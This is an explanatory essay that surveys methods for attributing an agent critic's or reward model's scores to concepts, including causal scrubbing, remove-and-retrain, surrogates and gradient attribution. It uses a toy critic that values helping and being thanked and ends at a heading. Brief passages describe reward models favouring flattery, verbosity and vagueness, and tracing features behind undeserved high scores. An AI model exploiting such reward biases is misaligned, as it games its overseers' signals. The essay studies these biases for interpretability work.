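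For several leading reward models, simply comparing groups of answers gave a much larger estimate of the effect of length than rewriting twice did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

They prove that the method works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and affect the score independently of everything else. Spelling corrections plausibly satisfy the first assumption, since GPT-4o makes them whichever way it is rewriting, but changes to the thanks would not. A language model asked to remove the help from "help a colleague and be thanked" may well remove the thanks too, because the plan would sound odd with only the thanks left, and then put both back in the second rewrite. Rewriting twice can't cancel this change, because it follows from the concept itself, so the measured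 effect would be 4, the joint value of help and thanks.

Even a perfect rewrite can yield different values for a concept depending on the starting point. Reber and colleagues distinguish an attribute's effect on answers that have it from its effect on answers that lack it. Under critic A, helping is worth 3 in both cases. Under critic B, it is worth 7 to the plan (1, 1) and −3 to the empty thought (0, 0). Baseline Shapley averaged these same two figures, which hides the difference between them.

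### Training a critic on matched pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used rewritten pairs to test what reward models favour. They made answers longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or fuller of jargon, then compared the models' choices with the majority view of three people. Across four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges, the choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices conflicted with people's more than half the time.

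In the reward models' training data, people tended to prefer answers with these features. When only one of two answers was formatted as a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. These correlations are much weaker than the perfect one between help and thanks, but they create a similar ambiguity, because a model can fit many of the choices by rewarding either an answer's quality or its form.

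Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the longer, vaguer or more flattering version was labelled as worse. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people preferred the altered answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Performance on a general benchmark held up. So training on examples that separate the features changes what a critic rewards, though most of the disagreement remained.

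In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train a reward model without listing the misleading features in advance. A language model improves or degrades an answer in one respect that matters, such as accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Length or style may change along with accuracy, so the researchers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question, where neither is relevant, and label them as equally good. This teaches the reward model to ignore the differences that remain. The method raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark by up to 5.4%, which is evidence of a better reward model but doesn't directly test whether any particular attribution is right.

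An investigator studying an existing agent can't use these methods as they are, because the extra training changes the critic she wants to measure. The labels she chooses also partly determine the result. If she trains the critic to value undeserved thanks at 1, removing helping from the plan will then give helping a value of 3, whatever the agent valued before. This training is most useful to a developer who can include such plans from the start and take their values from the rewards the agent actually receives.

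### Swaps that a hypothesis allows

Another way to keep replacements natural is to use a hypothesis about the network to decide which ones are legitimate. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, turns this idea into an algorithm. The investigator states which parts of the network matter for a behaviour and what each part represents. If she is right, the behaviour should persist when she replaces any part's activity with its activity on another input that has the same value for whatever that part represents.

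Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that one component checks whether the first number is greater than 3, another checks the second number, and a later one checks whether either test succeeded. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) give the same result on the first check, so the first component's activity on one can replace its activity on the other. Components that the hypothesis leaves out can take their activity from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, making every swap the hypothesis permits, and the investigator measures how much of the network's performance remains.

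The swapped-in activity comes from real inputs, as in plain random-draw ablation, but for every part that is important under the hypothesis, the hypothesis restricts which inputs can be drawn. Redwood Research prefers swapping to setting activity to zero or its mean because calling a part unimportant usually means that its activity carries no relevant information about the particular input. Later computation may still depend on the activity having its usual range and variety. A swap preserves that range and variety and breaks only the link with the input.

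In a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, the researchers' full hypothesis recovered 72% of performance, where 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is what remains when the correct answers are shuffled. For a second network, which continues repeated sequences, a simple account common at the time recovered 35%. Letting information flow along more paths raised this to 86%.

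However, the swapped activity doesn't form one coherent plan. Each piece is natural, but the full hypothesis about parentheses combined pieces from up to 51 inputs. Similarly, if the investigator hypothesizes that the critic uses only helping, she may draw thanks from any thought, which half the time turns (1, 1) into (1, 0). Under V = 4h the score stays at 4, as it should. It falls to 0 under V = 4t, to 3 under critic A and to −3 under critic B, so the hypothesis fails for all three. The mismatch doesn't invalidate this test, because a critic that ignored thanks wouldn't respond to it. But the size of the fall is no better a measure of what thanks is worth than under independent replacement, since it again includes critic B's penalty for the mismatch.

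Redwood Research also concedes that the method can't separate two perfectly correlated features. The investigator can discover that the critic uses one unit and ignores another, but she can't tell from the training thoughts whether the first unit represents helping or being thanked, because both labels permit the same swaps. She also can't test a swap if no other input has the required property. And a hypothesis can pass even if it omits something important, such as a mechanism that sometimes suppresses the one it describes.

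In a later comment, a co-author of the project called the measure the most reasonable available, but said he no longer knew what a score of 20% or 50% meant. He thought explanations should also be tested by whether they are useful, for instance in helping someone construct inputs that make the network fail.

### Training an intervention to land near natural states

The counterfactual latent loss, which Grant and colleagues recommend, aims at coherence more directly. It changes how DAS learns which directions to swap. Ordinary DAS training rewards a swap only for producing the expected output, so nothing keeps the edited state natural. The loss adds that pressure:

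1. The investigator works out which values the edited state should represent if the swap succeeds, for example class A in context 2.
2. She collects natural states that already have all those values and averages them into a target.
3. She penalises the edited state ĥ for its distance from the target g, using ½‖ĥ − g‖² − ½cos(ĥ, g), where the cosine measures how closely the two point in the same direction.
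4. She adds this penalty, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the usual DAS loss. Training changes only the directions for the swap, and the network itself stays fixed.

In a language model with seven billion parameters, small weights on the penalty reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. Grant and colleagues then tested a modified penalty that covers only the directions that affect behaviour, without the ordinary DAS loss. They trained a small network to sort artificial states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 of noise into ten classes. Ordinary DAS gave a divergence of 0.032 along the meaningful dimensions, and its swaps produced the right class 99.7% of the time. The modified penalty gave a divergence of 0.007 and the right class 99.9% of the time.

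The two losses therefore gave similar accuracy, but the new loss did better when the researchers learned the swap directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Swaps with more divergence in training transferred less well, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. This suggests that divergence matters even when every swap seems to work, although the evidence comes from one artificial task with known dimensions.

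An intervention can stay close to natural states without working through the network's usual mechanism. Liu and Chen note, as do Grant and colleagues, that the loss reduces all divergence, not just the harmful kind. Liu and Chen had more success with a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers. In versions of GPT-2 small with planted hidden pathways, it cut the share of DAS successes that came mainly through those pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty didn't help when they barred DAS from the directions that the model normally uses.

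For the plan about the colleague, the second step of the loss has nothing to average. Replacing help while keeping thanks should produce h = 0 and t = 1, but no thought in the original training data has those values. The investigator could take h = 0 from the thought (0, 0) and t = 1 from the thought (1, 1), but the target would then be (0, 1) again, the state she was trying to avoid.

Suppose every plan the agent has ever considered includes the concept "I am the one acting". Then there is no familiar plan without the concept, coherent or not, to compare against, and the concept's credit can't be computed. To find out what the concept is worth to the agent, the investigator would have to use the critic to score a kind of state it was never trained on, or train a critic on such states.

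## Training the critic to cope with a missing concept

Several research groups train networks on incomplete inputs. They think a network responds strangely to a gap because it never encountered one in training. An investigator could apply this idea to a critic in three ways: train a new critic without the concept, hide concepts at random while training the critic, or leave the critic unchanged and train a second network to predict its scores from incomplete plans.

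### Training again without the feature

Picard and colleagues judged attribution methods by replacing the pixels each ranked highest. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, had objected that a classifier's accuracy may fall in such tests either because the pixels carried information or because the altered photographs look like nothing in training. To separate the two causes, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, which cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop occurred because the network had not been trained on such images.

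The remove-and-retrain test compares attribution methods by deleting each method's top-ranked pixels from all the training and test photographs, then training five new networks on the altered images. A larger drop in accuracy counts as evidence of a better ranking. Three widely used methods appeared to work without retraining, but with it they did no better than choosing pixels at random.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, reached a similar conclusion about tabular data (this is Giles Hooker; Sara Hooker led the work on photographs). They studied permutation, which shuffles one feature's values across cases, in effect replacing them with random draws. If a model's inputs include gender and pregnancy, shuffling one of them makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

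In their main simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features. Five had a weight of 1, and two of those five were correlated with each other at 0.9. After training on 2,000 cases, random forests and neural networks both appeared to rely more on the correlated pair than on the other three, and often more than on a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models ranked the features correctly because they extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is linear.

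Hooker and Mentch then tried retraining without the feature, retraining with its values shuffled, and drawing its values conditionally on the others. These methods agreed on the ranking, and all of them gave the correlated features less importance than their weights implied. For a linear model, they prove that dropping a feature and retraining raises the average squared error by approximately

(weight)² × (the variance of the feature that the other features can't predict).

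Suppose one training thought in ten contains only one of help and thanks, as in the earlier table, and the rewards follow critic A's formula, V = 3h + t. The variance of h is 0.25, but only 0.09 remains once t is known, so dropping h adds 9 × 0.09 = 0.81 to the error. It would add 2.25 if the concepts were unrelated. Hooker and Mentch point out that dividing by the remaining variance recovers the weight. But when help and thanks always occur together, the added error and the remaining variance are both 0, so the division is impossible. Hooker and Mentch consider it more reliable to remove correlated features in pairs and retrain.

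Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeat the criticism of permutation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, but they restrict the replacement values instead of retraining the model.

### A new critic with different motives

The investigator can apply retraining to the plan "help a colleague and be thanked" by deleting helping (h) from every training thought and keeping the rewards. Thoughts without thanks (t) had a reward of 0 and thoughts with thanks had a reward of 4, so the new critic learns V = 4t. It still scores the plan at 4, so helping gets a credit of 0. If she deletes t instead, the new critic learns V = 4h and thanks gets a credit of 0. If she deletes both, the critic's best guess is the average reward of 2, so the pair gets a credit of 2. Conditional replacement gave the same credits.

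This calculation does not depend on the original critic's formula. Even if that formula was V = 4h, so that the agent cared only about helping, retraining without h produces V = 4t, which gives helping a value of 0. The investigator could have calculated that value from the record of rewards without examining the agent. An agent using the new critic would also behave differently whenever help and thanks did not occur together.

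Hooker and colleagues concede that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the rankings. They reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were not useful to the network or other pixels carry the same information. They delete pixels in stages so that a sudden drop can show when the last copy of some information has been removed. For the plan, that drop comes when the investigator deletes both concepts. The drop shows that help and thanks are interchangeable predictors of reward, but it doesn't show which one the agent values.

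### Making "missing" a familiar input

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, keep a single model and change how they train it. They argue that, for a given trained model, a drop in confidence has an unambiguous cause, which is that somebody replaced the features. They object instead that random starting weights can shape an explanation, the objection that Picard and colleagues cite. For example, if a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, an investigator might replace each word with a special mask symbol that was absent from training. Every attribution then depends on the model's score for that symbol.

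Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of each training text with most of its words removed. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same label as the full text. Hase and colleagues tested this with BERT, a language model, on six text-classification tasks:

- Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average.
- On one task, they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words. Models with the extra training were up to 22.9 points more accurate on these texts than ordinary models.
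- The choice of replacement almost stopped mattering. For ordinary models it had mattered a great deal, and averaging over words proposed by a generative model, the method closest to conditional replacement, was often more than 10 points worse than the best alternative.

The training also changed the explanations. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, random search found small sets of words that, on average, left an ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did. In the retrained models, the best sets found this way left confidence about 15 points lower. Hase and colleagues infer that an unfamiliar fragment can easily push an ordinary model to near certainty, so some explanations that seemed excellent were artifacts.

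The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model trained to predict labels from a few words should be good at it, but may not use those words in the same way when given the whole text. Hase and colleagues also admit that they can't guarantee that the training removes the influence of random starting weights.

For the plan, the critic needs a third input value for h that means "hidden", besides 0 for no help and 1 for help. If it is trained on the same rewards but with h hidden in some of the thoughts, it learns the average reward given whatever is visible. When h is hidden, that average is 4 if t = 1 and 0 if t = 0. When both concepts are hidden, it is 2. Removing helping from the plan therefore leaves the score at 4, so helping gets a credit of 0, as with conditional replacement.

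Using 0 to mark a hidden feature would be a mistake, because hiding the help in (1, 1) would create the training thought (0, 1) with a reward of 4. This would train the critic to value undeserved thanks as highly as earned thanks. Olsen and colleagues avoid this problem in their own networks by supplying a list of the hidden features alongside the data, so that the network can distinguish a real zero from a hidden value.

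The investigator must also hide concepts at random. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows the danger for remove-and-retrain with the example of a method that deletes pixels on the left or right of an image, depending on where the object is. A retrained classifier can then infer the class from the position of the hole. Similarly, if the investigator hid both concepts only in thoughts that contained them, the critic would learn to score a blank thought at 4, and hiding them would appear not to lower the score.

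Even with a separate marker and random hiding, the training can change the motives under study. A critic that began as V = 4h has to start using thanks, because thanks is its only clue to the reward when help is hidden. The critic still has not been trained on the state (0, 1), since "hidden" is a different input from 0.

### Correcting a frozen model's output

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, argue that retraining is often unnecessary. In one of their examples, a classifier recognises a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the image, even though the tumour remains visible. They leave the classifier unchanged and apply a linear correction, Wz + b, to its raw class scores z. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for an altered input matches the original prediction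 for the complete input. They report that, on medical images, text and tables, the correction reduced the bias and was competitive with, and sometimes better than, remedies that need more computation.

A critic has only one output, so the correction becomes aV + b. Suppose the investigator sets h to 0 in both training thoughts and chooses a and b to minimize the squared error between the corrected scores and the original scores of 0 and 4. The table shows the resulting credit for helping. Retraining the critic without h, or training it with h sometimes hidden, gives a credit of 0 in every row.

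| Original critic | Altered scores | Credit with zero replacement | Correction | Credit after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: V = 3h + t | 0 and 1 | 3 | 4V | 0 |
| B: V = 2h + 2t − 5(h − t)² | 0 and −3 | 7 | −(4/3)V | 0 |
| V = 4t | 0 and 4 | 0 | V | 0 |
| V = 4h | 0 and 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The correction removes critic B's mismatch penalty by using it as a sign that thanks is present, but it also removes the 3 points that helping contributes under critic A. Matching the original predictions is reasonable when the deleted pixels are irrelevant to a diagnosis, but it pushes the deleted concept's credit towards zero when that concept's value is what the investigator wants to measure. Only V = 4h keeps some credit for helping, because its altered scores carry no information about thanks for the correction to use.

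### A second network that imitates the critic

Training a surrogate also leaves the original model unchanged. Frye and colleagues trained one to predict a model's output from incomplete inputs. *FastSHAP* (2021) estimates Shapley values quickly and, by default, uses a surrogate to score incomplete inputs. *FW-Shapley* (2025) uses the same design for classifiers.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to learned value functions, which makes their work the closest to the problem of an agent's critic. They train the surrogate V̂ to minimise

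E[(V(s) − V̂(s | C))²],

where s is a state the agent visits under its current behaviour and C is a random set of visible features. V̂ can't reproduce V(s) exactly, because different states can look the same when some features are hidden. The best it can do is return the critic's average score over all visited states that match on the visible features.

If the investigator hides each of 100 concepts by coin toss, the surrogate will almost never be trained on a plan with only one missing. Covert and colleagues therefore choose the number of visible features first, with every number equally likely, and then choose which features to show. With 100 concepts, about one training example in 101 would be missing exactly one.

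For critic B, an ideal surrogate gives the plan a score of 4 when help is hidden. It can never return −3, because its output is an average of scores between 0 and 4. Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, propose a related check for classifiers. They train a second model on shuffled labels. If removing features makes the real model perform worse than the shuffled-label model, they suspect that unfamiliar inputs are the cause. They also note that researchers disagree about how to interpret detailed explanations from retrained surrogates.

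Part of the disagreement is about whether a surrogate reveals the original agent's motives or its own. Hase and colleagues object that a model trained specifically for evaluation may not reflect how the original works. This objection applies less to a surrogate than to a critic retrained on rewards, because the surrogate learns from the original critic's scores, including its mistakes. If the original critic gave the plan a 6 when the true reward was 4, a surrogate would learn 6 and a retrained critic would learn 4.

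But the surrogate learns only from the critic's scores for complete, familiar thoughts. Critic A, critic B, V = 4h and V = 4t agree on all of those, so they have the same ideal surrogate, and helping gets 0 under each. Leaving the original critic unchanged protects the agent from the experiment, but it doesn't show which concept the critic uses. A surrogate therefore has the same uses and limits as conditional replacement.

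### An agent that keeps learning

Hooker and colleagues, Hase and colleagues, and Sridhar and colleagues experimented on classifiers, whose developers can prepare altered training data in advance. Reward models would be practical critics to try the same training on, since developers already have the answers and human preferences it requires. Nadaf argues more generally that interpretability work on reward models should happen alongside their training, not after it.

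Nobody has tried hiding concepts in a brain-like agent of the kind Byrnes describes, so the requirements given here come from reasoning rather than experiments. The agent's thoughts would first need a way to represent "unknown". In a brain, low activity for "helping" might mean that the plan involves no help or only that the agent isn't thinking about help. If the critic can't tell these apart, hiding the concept risks teaching it to value undeserved thanks.

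The investigator would also have to keep hiding concepts throughout the agent's life, because the agent's desires change with every reward. If the agent used the incomplete thoughts to choose its actions, hiding the concept of help could change which plans it carried out, and so which rewards it learned from. The investigator could avoid this by waiting until the agent wasn't acting and then replaying its past thoughts with concepts hidden, but the replay would still change the critic.

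A surrogate trained on a record of the agent's thoughts and scores would not interfere with the agent, but it would need further training as the critic changed. Beechey and Şimşek chose a learned surrogate partly because a network can continue training when the agent's behaviour changes, whereas estimates from sampling would have to start again. A surrogate that lagged behind the critic could still produce false credit. Suppose a week of unusually warm thanks raised the critic's score for the plan from 4 to 5, while the surrogate still predicted 4 with help hidden. Helping would then appear to be worth 1 point only because the surrogate was out of date.

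## Reading the contribution from the critic without removing anything

Every method so far needs a score for a plan with something missing, whether that score comes from the original critic, a retrained one or a surrogate. These methods would be unnecessary if the critic added up one term per concept. The investigator could then read the term for "being thanked" from the complete plan, without giving the critic an unfamiliar state.

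Suppose the critic's score is V = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b, where each c is a concept's activity, each w is a fixed weight and b is a constant. The first concept then contributes w₁c₁. Setting c₁ to 0 would lower the score by w₁c₁ whatever else the plan contained, so reading the contribution from the critic gives the same value as removing the concept. Critic A (V = 3h + t) has this form. In the plan "help a colleague and be thanked", helping (h) contributes 3 and thanks (t) contributes 1.

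The reading, like zero replacement, depends on how the world model encodes helping. With the encoding u = 2h − 1, helping contributes only 1.5 points, and the other 1.5 become part of the constant.

### Byrnes's additive claim

Byrnes thinks the brain's critic has roughly this form. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, he gives the example of imagining a teddy bear on your bed. The valence of that thought combines your valence for this bear, teddy bears in general, things on your bed and fuzzy things, with weights that depend on what you are paying attention to.

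He calls the combination both additive and a kind of weighted average, and the difference matters for attribution. If helping is worth 6, thanks 2, and a plan's value is their average of 4, then thanks supply 1 of the 4 points, but removing them would raise the value to 6.

The claim has obvious counterexamples. Someone who hates traffic likes the thought of avoiding it, and people enjoy the thought of a hated enemy's defeat, though both thoughts involve the hated thing. In an answer rewritten in June 2026, Byrnes suggests that the person avoiding traffic mostly imagines clear roads, which are pleasant in themselves. He explains the enemy case by innate drives that override the critic's estimate. He claims linearity only for the estimate, and says he feels strongly about it for neuroanatomical and algorithmic reasons that he does not give there. Being thanked may be another override, since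 Byrnes traces the pleasure of approval to an innate drive. If so, a sum read from the critic would leave out part of what makes the plan attractive.

Byrnes also treats "the enemy as an object of righteous anger" as a separate concept with its own positive valence. A sceptical reader objected that one can always add such a concept after the fact, and asked what determines which concepts belong on the list. Byrnes conceded that he had deliberately not explained or justified the additive claim. If it was wrong, he would bet that a weaker version was true, perhaps that valence is approximately linear under certain circumstances, and he thought this would be enough for what he wanted to explain.

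Critic B (V = 2h + 2t − 5(h − t)²) shows why the list of concepts matters. It isn't additive in helping and thanks. But if we add a third concept, m, which is 1 when exactly one of the other two is present and 0 otherwise, then V = 2h + 2t − 5m gives the same scores at all four corners of the square. Since m is 0 in the original plan, helping and thanks each contribute 2. We can do the same for any critic, because with n concepts that are either present or absent, every scoring rule is a constant plus a weighted sum over the 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of concepts. The additive claim is therefore informative about a critic only if the list is short and fixed in advance.

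### The exact sum in a reward model

In a reward model, the architecture fixes the list of terms. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the reward is that total at the last word position multiplied by the weight vector w, plus a constant. The reward therefore splits into

r = w·e + Σ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b,

where e is the initial representation of the text. The term aₗ is the output of layer l's attention component, which moves information between words, and mₗ is the output of its MLP, which processes each word position separately. Nadaf calls the calculation of these terms component attribution. It takes about 10 seconds for a pair of answers, compared with about 30 minutes to patch every component.

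The network rescales the total according to its size before applying w. This complicates the equation because each term's effect then depends slightly on all the others. Nadaf treats the rescaling as part of w and accepts a small inconsistency.

The terms belong to layers rather than to the concepts the investigator wants to measure. She can get closer to concepts by applying a sparse autoencoder to the final state. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use one to produce what they call a scorecard. They assume no access to the reward model used to train a chatbot, so they first reconstruct a reward function by comparing the chatbot's answers before and after training. They then write the reconstructed reward as a sum of terms ωᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is a feature's activity and ωᵢ is w multiplied by that feature's direction.

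To find the features behind undeserved high scores, Beigi and colleagues take each feature's contribution, subtract its average across ordinary answers, and divide by its standard deviation. They do this because the largest raw terms would include features, such as helpfulness, that matter for every answer. So they still need a baseline, even though they remove nothing. They also acknowledge that different reward functions can produce the same behaviour, so the scorecard may not describe the original reward model.

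In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid the reconstruction by building the sum into the reward model. They attach a sparse autoencoder's encoder to a middle layer of a language model, discard the later layers and train a weight for each feature on human preferences. Their largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, while a conventional model with 7.5 billion parameters scored 71.8. Changing the weight of one safety-related feature raised the scores of good answers to safety questions and hardly moved other scores.

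This is good evidence that a critic can have an additive last step without losing accuracy. But the layers that compute the features' activities are still nonlinear. And if two features always occur together, the preferences don't determine how to divide the weight between them.

### Gradient times activity

If a critic isn't a sum, the investigator can approximate it with a sum near the plan she is studying. The gradient gives how fast the score changes with small changes in each concept's activity. Multiplying this rate by the concept's activity gives the concept's credit. For critic B, the rate for helping is 2 − 10(h − t), which equals 2 at (1, 1) because a squared mismatch has zero slope where the mismatch is zero.

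| Critic | Helping: gradient × activity | Thanks: gradient × activity | Sum of the credits | Fall in score when h is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: V = 3h + t | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| B: V = 2h + 2t − 5(h − t)² | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| V = 4t | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| V = 4ht | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The credits for the first three critics add up to the plan's score of 4, and they no longer include the 5-point penalty that inflated critic B's credit under removal. But the credits describe only the plan as it stands, so they don't show that critic B would score anonymous help at −3.

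In the last row, the critic V = 4ht also fits the training thoughts, but its credits sum to twice the plan's score. Integrated gradients, an established remedy, averages the gradient along a path from a reference to the plan. With the straight path from (0, 0), each concept gets a credit of 2. But the average relies on states that did not occur in training, such as half-help with half-thanks.

Even when the credits for helping and thanks have the right sum, training may not have determined how to split it between them. Every critic of the form V = ah + (4 − a)t − k(h − t)² fits the training thoughts, and at (1, 1) its gradient credits helping with a and thanks with 4 − a. Removal credited helping with a + k, so using the gradient eliminates k but leaves a undetermined. Training taught the critic how the score changes when help and thanks rise together, but the split depends on how it changes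 when one rises and the other falls, and no training thought varied in that direction.

If critic A learned by gradient descent, its weights for help and thanks must have differed by 2 from the start, because training changes both equally. The reading describes critic A accurately, and it predicts that the agent would prefer anonymous help to undeserved thanks. But the agent did not learn that preference from its rewards.

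A hidden pathway can also make the gradient wrong even for small changes. The ReLU version of critic B has two penalty units that are both exactly at their threshold when h = t. The usual software sets the slope of a ReLU to 0 there, so it reports a gradient of 2 for helping. But lowering h by only 0.01 activates one of the units and lowers the score by 0.07, a slope of 7.

### How well gradients predict patching

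Attribution patching applies the same idea to activation patching. It multiplies the gradient by the change in activity that a patch would make, to estimate the effect of patching every component from a single backward pass. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, checked these estimates against real patching in language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. The rank correlation between the two methods ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One attention component ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the gradient estimate.

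They traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The leading term of the error is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activity and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Adding this term to the estimate reduced the error on one task in an eight-billion-parameter model from 19.8% to 8.4%, and doing so in five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5%. On another task, where the patches made larger changes, a single correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%.

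For critic B, setting h to 0 means δ = (−1, 0). The gradient estimate of the change is −2 and the correction adds −5, for a total of −7, which is the change that removal produces. Zhang and Wang count the 5 points missing from the gradient estimate as an error because they treat the patching result as correct. An investigator who regards the mismatch penalty as a distortion would prefer the uncorrected estimate.

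Their diagnostic is useful to her in either case. It is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, which is 2.5 for critic B and 0 for critic A. She can calculate it at the familiar state (1, 1) and learn, before removing anything, that removal would give a different answer from the gradient. In one of their models, flagging every estimate above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. The method also assumes a smooth function. In the ReLU version of critic B, the slope changes abruptly at a single point and the software computes zero curvature, so the diagnostic would be 0 and miss the problem.

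### Attribution and patching in two reward models

In a preprint from April 2026, Nadaf studied reward models, which Zhang and Wang had not, and found much less agreement. He examined two open models with 32 layers each, Skywork and ArmoRM. Skywork produces a single score, while ArmoRM scores an answer on 19 objectives and blends the scores with weights that depend on the prompt.

He calculated the attribution terms for about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected answers per model. The last MLP's term was among the ten largest for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in every category he listed. He then took the first pair in each of three categories and patched all 64 attention and MLP components, one at a time, with activity from the rejected answer. The table shows the rank correlation between the size of a component's attribution and the size of its patching effect.

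| Category of the pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For the helpfulness pair on Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 reward units. The earliest components had the largest patching effects, at 30.31 for the first MLP, 11.53 for the second and 6.09 for the first attention component. The late MLPs had almost no patching effect. For the correctness pair, attention components in the middle layers had the largest patching effects, between 13 and 16 units.

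This is thin evidence for a general claim. Nadaf is the only author, and each correlation comes from one pair of answers, a limit he acknowledges. Three of the six correlations, all negative, are statistically significant at the 5% level, but the test treats the 64 components as independent, which they aren't. Nadaf's text counts only two as significant, which doesn't match his figures. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary correlation was 0.42 and the rank correlation was 0.125, so a few extreme components can change the result. The ArmoRM attributions are also approximate, because he used the average direction of the 19 objectives instead of the blend the model applies to each prompt.

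### Why the two rankings might disagree

Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy. He thinks other paths through the network compensate when someone replaces a late MLP, but nothing later can restore what an early layer supplied. If so, both figures are correct, because attribution measures what each component contributes and patching measures what the network can't do without.

Redundancy can't easily explain the result for the last MLP, which had the largest attribution, because no later layer can compensate for it. Its output goes directly into the total, so replacing it at the last word position should change the reward by the difference between the old and new terms, apart from the rescaling.

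The patching procedure may provide a simpler explanation. Nadaf's software copies activity position by position, stopping at the end of the shorter text. If the rejected answer is shorter, the last position of the preferred answer keeps its own activity. The last MLP can affect the reward only through that position, so its patching effect would be 0 however much it contributed. Alternatively, 5.60 may be the MLP's contribution to the preferred answer alone, and its contribution to the rejected answer may be about the same. Nadaf doesn't specify which figure he reports.

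Indirect effects can explain the large effects of the early layers without redundancy or compensation. Attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the total. The first MLP adds little that w responds to, but every later layer uses its output. Patching includes these indirect effects, so it could disagree with attribution even if every state were familiar. The gradients that Zhang and Wang tested also include them, which may be one reason those gradients agreed better with patching.

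The patched states may also be off-distribution. The first MLP's effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected answers on Skywork's helpfulness pairs. Unless this pair had an unusually large gap, the patched network's score was well outside the range between the scores of the two answers.

This kind of conflict is likely because two answers to the same question rarely have the same word in the same position. Patching the first MLP combines its activity for the words of one answer with the rest of the network's activity for the words of another. The matched sentences in Li and Janson's tests largely avoided this problem because they shared most of their words. Nadaf's software has a test for unfamiliar states, but he reports no results from it. He could separate the explanations by repeating the comparison on answers of equal length that differ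 in a single word and using gradients that include the indirect effects.

### Adding a concept instead of removing one

Nadaf also tested whether Skywork's score responds additively to six concepts: agreement, verbosity, helpfulness, formality, confidence and hedging. For each concept, he computed a direction v by averaging the difference in activity between answers that had more of it and answers that had less. He then added αv to the model's state, with α between −2 and 2, and recorded the change in reward. On Skywork, the change was almost exactly proportional to α. Each unit of the agreement direction added 1.002 reward units, and each unit of the hedging direction added 0.711. The effects on ArmoRM were about a hundredth as large.

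The straight line here is weak evidence that the critic adds up concepts. By default, the software adds the direction at the final layer, where only the rescaling and the multiplication by w remain, so the response would be nearly straight even if everything before that layer were highly nonlinear. For all six concepts on Skywork, the slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine of the angle between v and w, which fits this explanation and means that the intervention adds almost no information beyond the angle. Adding the directions at an early layer would be a better test of additivity.

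The results also raise doubts about what the directions represent. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet adding either direction raised Skywork's score by about the same amount. Adding the verbosity direction also raised the score, but when Nadaf compared answers with the same content at different lengths, Skywork scored the shorter ones higher. He had only three such pairs, so that result is uncertain. A direction taken from the average difference between answers can include anything else that differed between them, and multiplying it by w then gives the exact contribution of a mixture of concepts.

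## Whether compensation belongs in the answer

People who agree on a replacement value can still disagree about what the resulting change in score means. Real networks compute a score in many steps, and when an investigator removes one part, later parts often change and make up for some of the loss. If the score falls only a little, the removed part may have contributed little, or it may have contributed a lot and later parts compensated for its removal.

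### Direct and total effects

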